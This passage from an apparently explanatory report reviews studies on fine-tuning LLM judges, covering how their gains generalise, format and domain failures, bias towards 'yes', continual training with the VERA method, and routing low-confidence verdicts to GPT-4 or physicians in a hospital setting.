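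Most of the benefit of fine-tuning still carried over to unseen questions. On newer answers, Mistral-24B trained with SFT and DPO was 81.3% accurate on training questions and 71.1% accurate on unseen ones, where the untuned model scored 38.0%. These results show no sign of a harmful shortcut, although fine-tuning could have introduced new errors that were outnumbered by the ones it corrected.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 14 subjects, which the team used with two of the three base models. Judges trained on older answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer ones, compared with 1.3 and 1.4 for the untuned models. The tuned judges lost 1.2 to 4.5 points on unseen questions. The hospital should therefore keep all answers to a given question together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, its test will overestimate how well the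 judge handles new questions.

### The task-specific classifier finding

Before these experiments, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a judge into a task-specific classifier, which fits one kind of data and loses the general abilities of its base model. They trained new judges on the data used to train four published judges. Their base models were Vicuna-7B, which they trained both as a generative judge and with a new classification head, and DeBERTa-v3-large, which is about 20 times smaller and not designed to generate text.

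| Training and test data | Generative Vicuna | Vicuna classifier | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (accuracy, %) | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| PandaLM (accuracy, %) | 72.4 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Auto-J (agreement, %) | 47.6 | 46.8 | 31.7 |
| Prometheus (correlation) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the much larger Vicuna on three of the four datasets. The team suggests that it did worse on Auto-J's dataset because many of the cases were too long to fit in its input. On Prometheus's test data, the three judges' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

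These results suggest that within the trained task, the labels can largely determine a judge's verdicts, whatever its base model. This is consistent with the lasting differences between reward models that Christian and colleagues found, because those appeared in one-word answers far from the training data.

The published judges did badly when the scoring format changed. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and when Huang and colleagues had it compare pairs of answers from JudgeLM's test set, it was right 24.6% of the time. It reached 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the team compared the scores, so part of the problem was the format. JudgeLM did badly at scoring single answers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with Prometheus's reference scores, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus itself.

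New instructions also had little effect. Auto-J detected made-up claims in answers to questions 58.3% of the time with a prompt written for that purpose and 59.6% of the time with its ordinary prompt. The judge may still have been applying the standard from its training labels. However, these tests didn't include the untuned base models, which may also have been poor at the new tasks. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning destroyed a general ability is plausible, but these comparisons don't establish it.

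### Toxic and unsafe text

Zhu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about their model, JudgeLM. They tested the 33-billion-parameter version on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots, although its training labels covered the general quality of answers. JudgeLM was right 89.7% of the time, the same as OpenAI's specialised moderation service and slightly better than GPT-4, at 88.1%. They used a January 2024 release of the test set, so this result probably wasn't in the original 2023 paper.

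The precision and recall that Zhu and colleagues report imply that only about one case in eight was toxic, so a judge that called everything harmless would be right about 87% of the time. The F1 scores are therefore better evidence than these accuracies that JudgeLM can detect toxic messages, and its F1 nearly matched GPT-4's (60.3 against 60.9). The test shows that JudgeLM could handle an unfamiliar task, but without a result for the untuned Vicuna-33B, it doesn't show whether that ability came from the task labels.

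Huang and colleagues also used ToxicChat and found 87.4% accuracy for Auto-J, 77.1% for Prometheus and 94.5% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score differs by 6 points between the two studies, so their set-ups are too different to compare the judges directly. On SALAD-Bench, where a judge chooses the safer of two answers, the three fine-tuned judges they tested scored from 57% to 87%, while GPT-4 scored 99%. Good general judges can therefore be unreliable on safety, but without the base models' scores we can't tell which failure occurred.

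### A chart judge that fell below its base model

The clearest case of fine-tuning causing new errors comes from a judge of text about images. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct on 9,725 verdicts that Gemini-1.5-Pro had written about chart descriptions and answers to questions about charts. On pairs of answers about new charts, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.7%.

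The team then tested the judge on about 3,000 pairs of captions for images of molecules, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. The untuned model scored 80.3% and the tuned judge 49.5%. The formula for new errors implies that on at least 30.7% of all pairs, or roughly 920, the tuned judge was wrong and its base model was right. A return to the base model's verdicts can't explain the drop, because it would have kept accuracy near 80%.

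The study doesn't identify what the judge learned instead. It may have learned to rely more on surface features, since fine-tuning raised a combined measure of position and length bias from 63.5% to 79.5% on the chart data. It may also have learned to declare ties often, since 2,000 of the 4,924 training pairs were ties. Fine-tuning might also have damaged knowledge the base model needed. The captions came from only two models, so a judge with a fixed preference for one model's style could score very high or very low without understanding the molecules. Breaking down the errors by verdict, position and captioning model would help separate these explanations.

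Laskar and colleagues also found that a judge trained only to compare pairs of answers failed at scoring single answers, and that one trained only to score single answers failed at comparing pairs. Both judges had the same base model, so this supports Huang and colleagues' view that training on one format can make a judge unreliable in another. Averaging the two judges' weights improved on their separate results.

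### Gains that stay in the trained domain

The problem persists with newer base models. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) studied decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability. Some of the tasks are multiple-choice questions, but others resemble judging, such as deciding whether evidence meets a rule. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on three mixtures of human-labelled data. The first contained only intent classification, in which the model decides what a customer wants. The second added reasoning tasks, and the third also added long documents.

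| Training data | Training steps | Banking77 (%) | MMLU (%) | JevBench (%) | "Yes" answers on JevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.0 | 77.1 | 81.4 | 36 |
| Intent | 2,984 | 76.7 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 49 |
| Intent and reasoning | 938 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 43 |
| Intent, reasoning and long documents | 375 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 45 |

All three mixtures improved accuracy on Banking77, a test of identifying what a bank's customers want. They improved it little or not at all on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and none beat the untuned model on JevBench, a set of 231 varied decisions. The gains stayed in the domains that the training data covered. The two broader mixtures left MMLU accuracy within a point of the untuned model's, as we would expect if the judge mostly kept its base model's verdicts there, but confirming that would require comparing individual errors.

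The model trained only on intent got 15 fewer JevBench items right than its base model and answered "yes" 13 more times. Li and Wagle attribute this to a bias towards "yes" learned from the intent data. This may be because intent labels usually reward finding an option that fits, while checking evidence often requires rejecting the claim. Even entirely correct intent labels could therefore teach a habit that causes errors when checking evidence.

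Whether a small model benefits overall depends partly on how good it was before fine-tuning. With the full mixture, Qwen3-0.6B improved from 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, the trained domain, but only from 56.7% to 58.0% on JevBench, a gain of three right answers among 231 varied decisions.

### Mixed training data

Adding reasoning tasks and long documents to the training data recovered most of Qwen3.5-4B's loss on JevBench. The long documents seem to have an effect separate from that of the reasoning tasks. The untuned model got 21 of the benchmark's long items right, the first two tuned versions got 17, and the version trained on long documents got 22. Li and Wagle write that balanced reasoning data eliminates the bias towards "yes", but their counts of "yes" answers remain 7 and 9 above the untuned model's, so the bias probably only weakened.

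The mixtures may not explain all of the improvement. The intent-only run had almost eight times as many training steps as the run with all three kinds of data, and the shorter training could have preserved more of the base model's ability. Li and Wagle also chose later mixtures partly by studying errors on JevBench, and they call these evaluations exploratory. A fair test would train each mixture for the same number of steps and use a new benchmark.

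When trained on the mixture with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the model scored 84.0% on JevBench. It got nine more answers right than with full fine-tuning and six more than with no fine-tuning. Both fine-tuned versions included a penalty for changing the base model's word probabilities outside the choice between the options. The differences are small for a test of 231 items, but they suggest that a judge can improve in its trained domain without losing accuracy elsewhere.

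JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more often, both with and without reference answers, when its training data mixed the two formats. Zhu and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 examples without references. Its agreement with GPT-4 was 75.9% in tests without references and 73.1% in tests with them, although a reference should make judging easier. When the training data included references for some cases and not for others, agreement was 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them. The base model could evidently learn to use a reference, but labels from reference-free cases had not taught it to.

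### Continual training

Singh and colleagues tested whether further training can adapt a judge trained on older answers to newer ones. They gave three DPO-trained judges one more epoch of training on newer answers. Accuracy on newer answers rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and didn't change for Ministral-8B. All three remained about 4 points behind judges trained only on newer answers.

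The team concludes that continual training gives a more balanced adaptation and that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears. The accuracies don't support the second claim. The accuracy gap between older and newer answers shrank, but for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B mainly because accuracy on older answers fell, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. The continually trained judges had only one pass through the newer data, while those trained from scratch had three, so longer training might have helped.

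Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, used a more selective form of continual training. Their method estimates from a judge's activations how likely each verdict is to be right. For every possible verdict $c$, they subtract the average activations of wrong verdicts from those of right ones:

$$v_c = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{right}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{wrong})$$

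A new verdict gets a high reliability score if its activations point in the direction $v_c$. The method compares only cases with the same verdict, so the difference between "A wins" and "B wins" isn't mixed up with the difference between right and wrong. During training, errors with low reliability scores get a stronger correction. Cases where the estimate and the outcome differ most, such as confident-looking errors, are reused in later rounds.

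Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on JudgeLM's data, then updated them with five batches of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, 31,340 comparisons in total. They tested the judges on four benchmarks not used in training. These are the results for the 14B model, in per cent.

| Benchmark | JudgeLM data only | Then ordinary DPO on Arena data | Then VERA on Arena data |
|---|---|---|---|
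| MT-Bench | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Auto-J | 60.7 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| JudgeBench | 60.2 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 55.0 | 57.1 | 70.2 |

Ordinary DPO on the new preferences barely helped outside LLMBar, so more labels alone were not enough. VERA's largest gain came on LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. This suggests that the judge came to rely less on surface features, but we can't tell whether that reliance began in pretraining or fine-tuning, because the comparison has no results for untuned Qwen3. Xu and colleagues also report that the update worsened performance on the safety part of RewardBench 2.

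VERA, a method for updating judges, was also tested on changes over time in a private auditing task, where the judge marks cases as critical or not. The judge started with about 65,000 verified cases and received four later batches of feedback. On 894 cases from a later period, when the share of critical cases had changed substantially, VERA found more of the critical cases than the best other updating method, with a relative improvement of 16.1% for the 8B model and 8.8% for the 14B model. A judge can find more critical cases by flagging more cases, so its verdicts may not have become more accurate overall.

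### Passing uncertain cases to another judge

A developer can also leave the tuned judge unchanged and use it only where it seems confident. To estimate the confidence gained from fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues measured how concentrated the judge's word probabilities were and subtracted the same measure for its base model. They then gave the less confident half of cases to GPT-4.

Giving GPT-4 the half of the cases where JudgeLM-7B was less confident raised accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 82.8% to 96.4%. GPT-4 alone scored 98.8%, so giving it a random half would have produced about 91%, and selecting by confidence added roughly 5 or 6 points. On PandaLM's test data, the combination scored 75.1%, compared with about 72% for a random half. Subtracting the base model's confidence didn't always help. On SALAD-Bench, JudgeLM was right on 95.1% of the more confident half when confidence was measured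 from JudgeLM's probabilities alone, and on 91.6% after the subtraction.

The hospital could send the uncertain half to its physicians instead. Their verdicts would also supply labels from the new domain. However, the experiments with newer answers used tens of thousands of examples, so they don't show how much a few hundred would improve the judge. A confidence measure may miss the most serious shortcuts, since a judge that has learned to accept terse answers could be very confident when it accepts a wrong one. The physicians should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts and compare the errors they find with the base model's errors.
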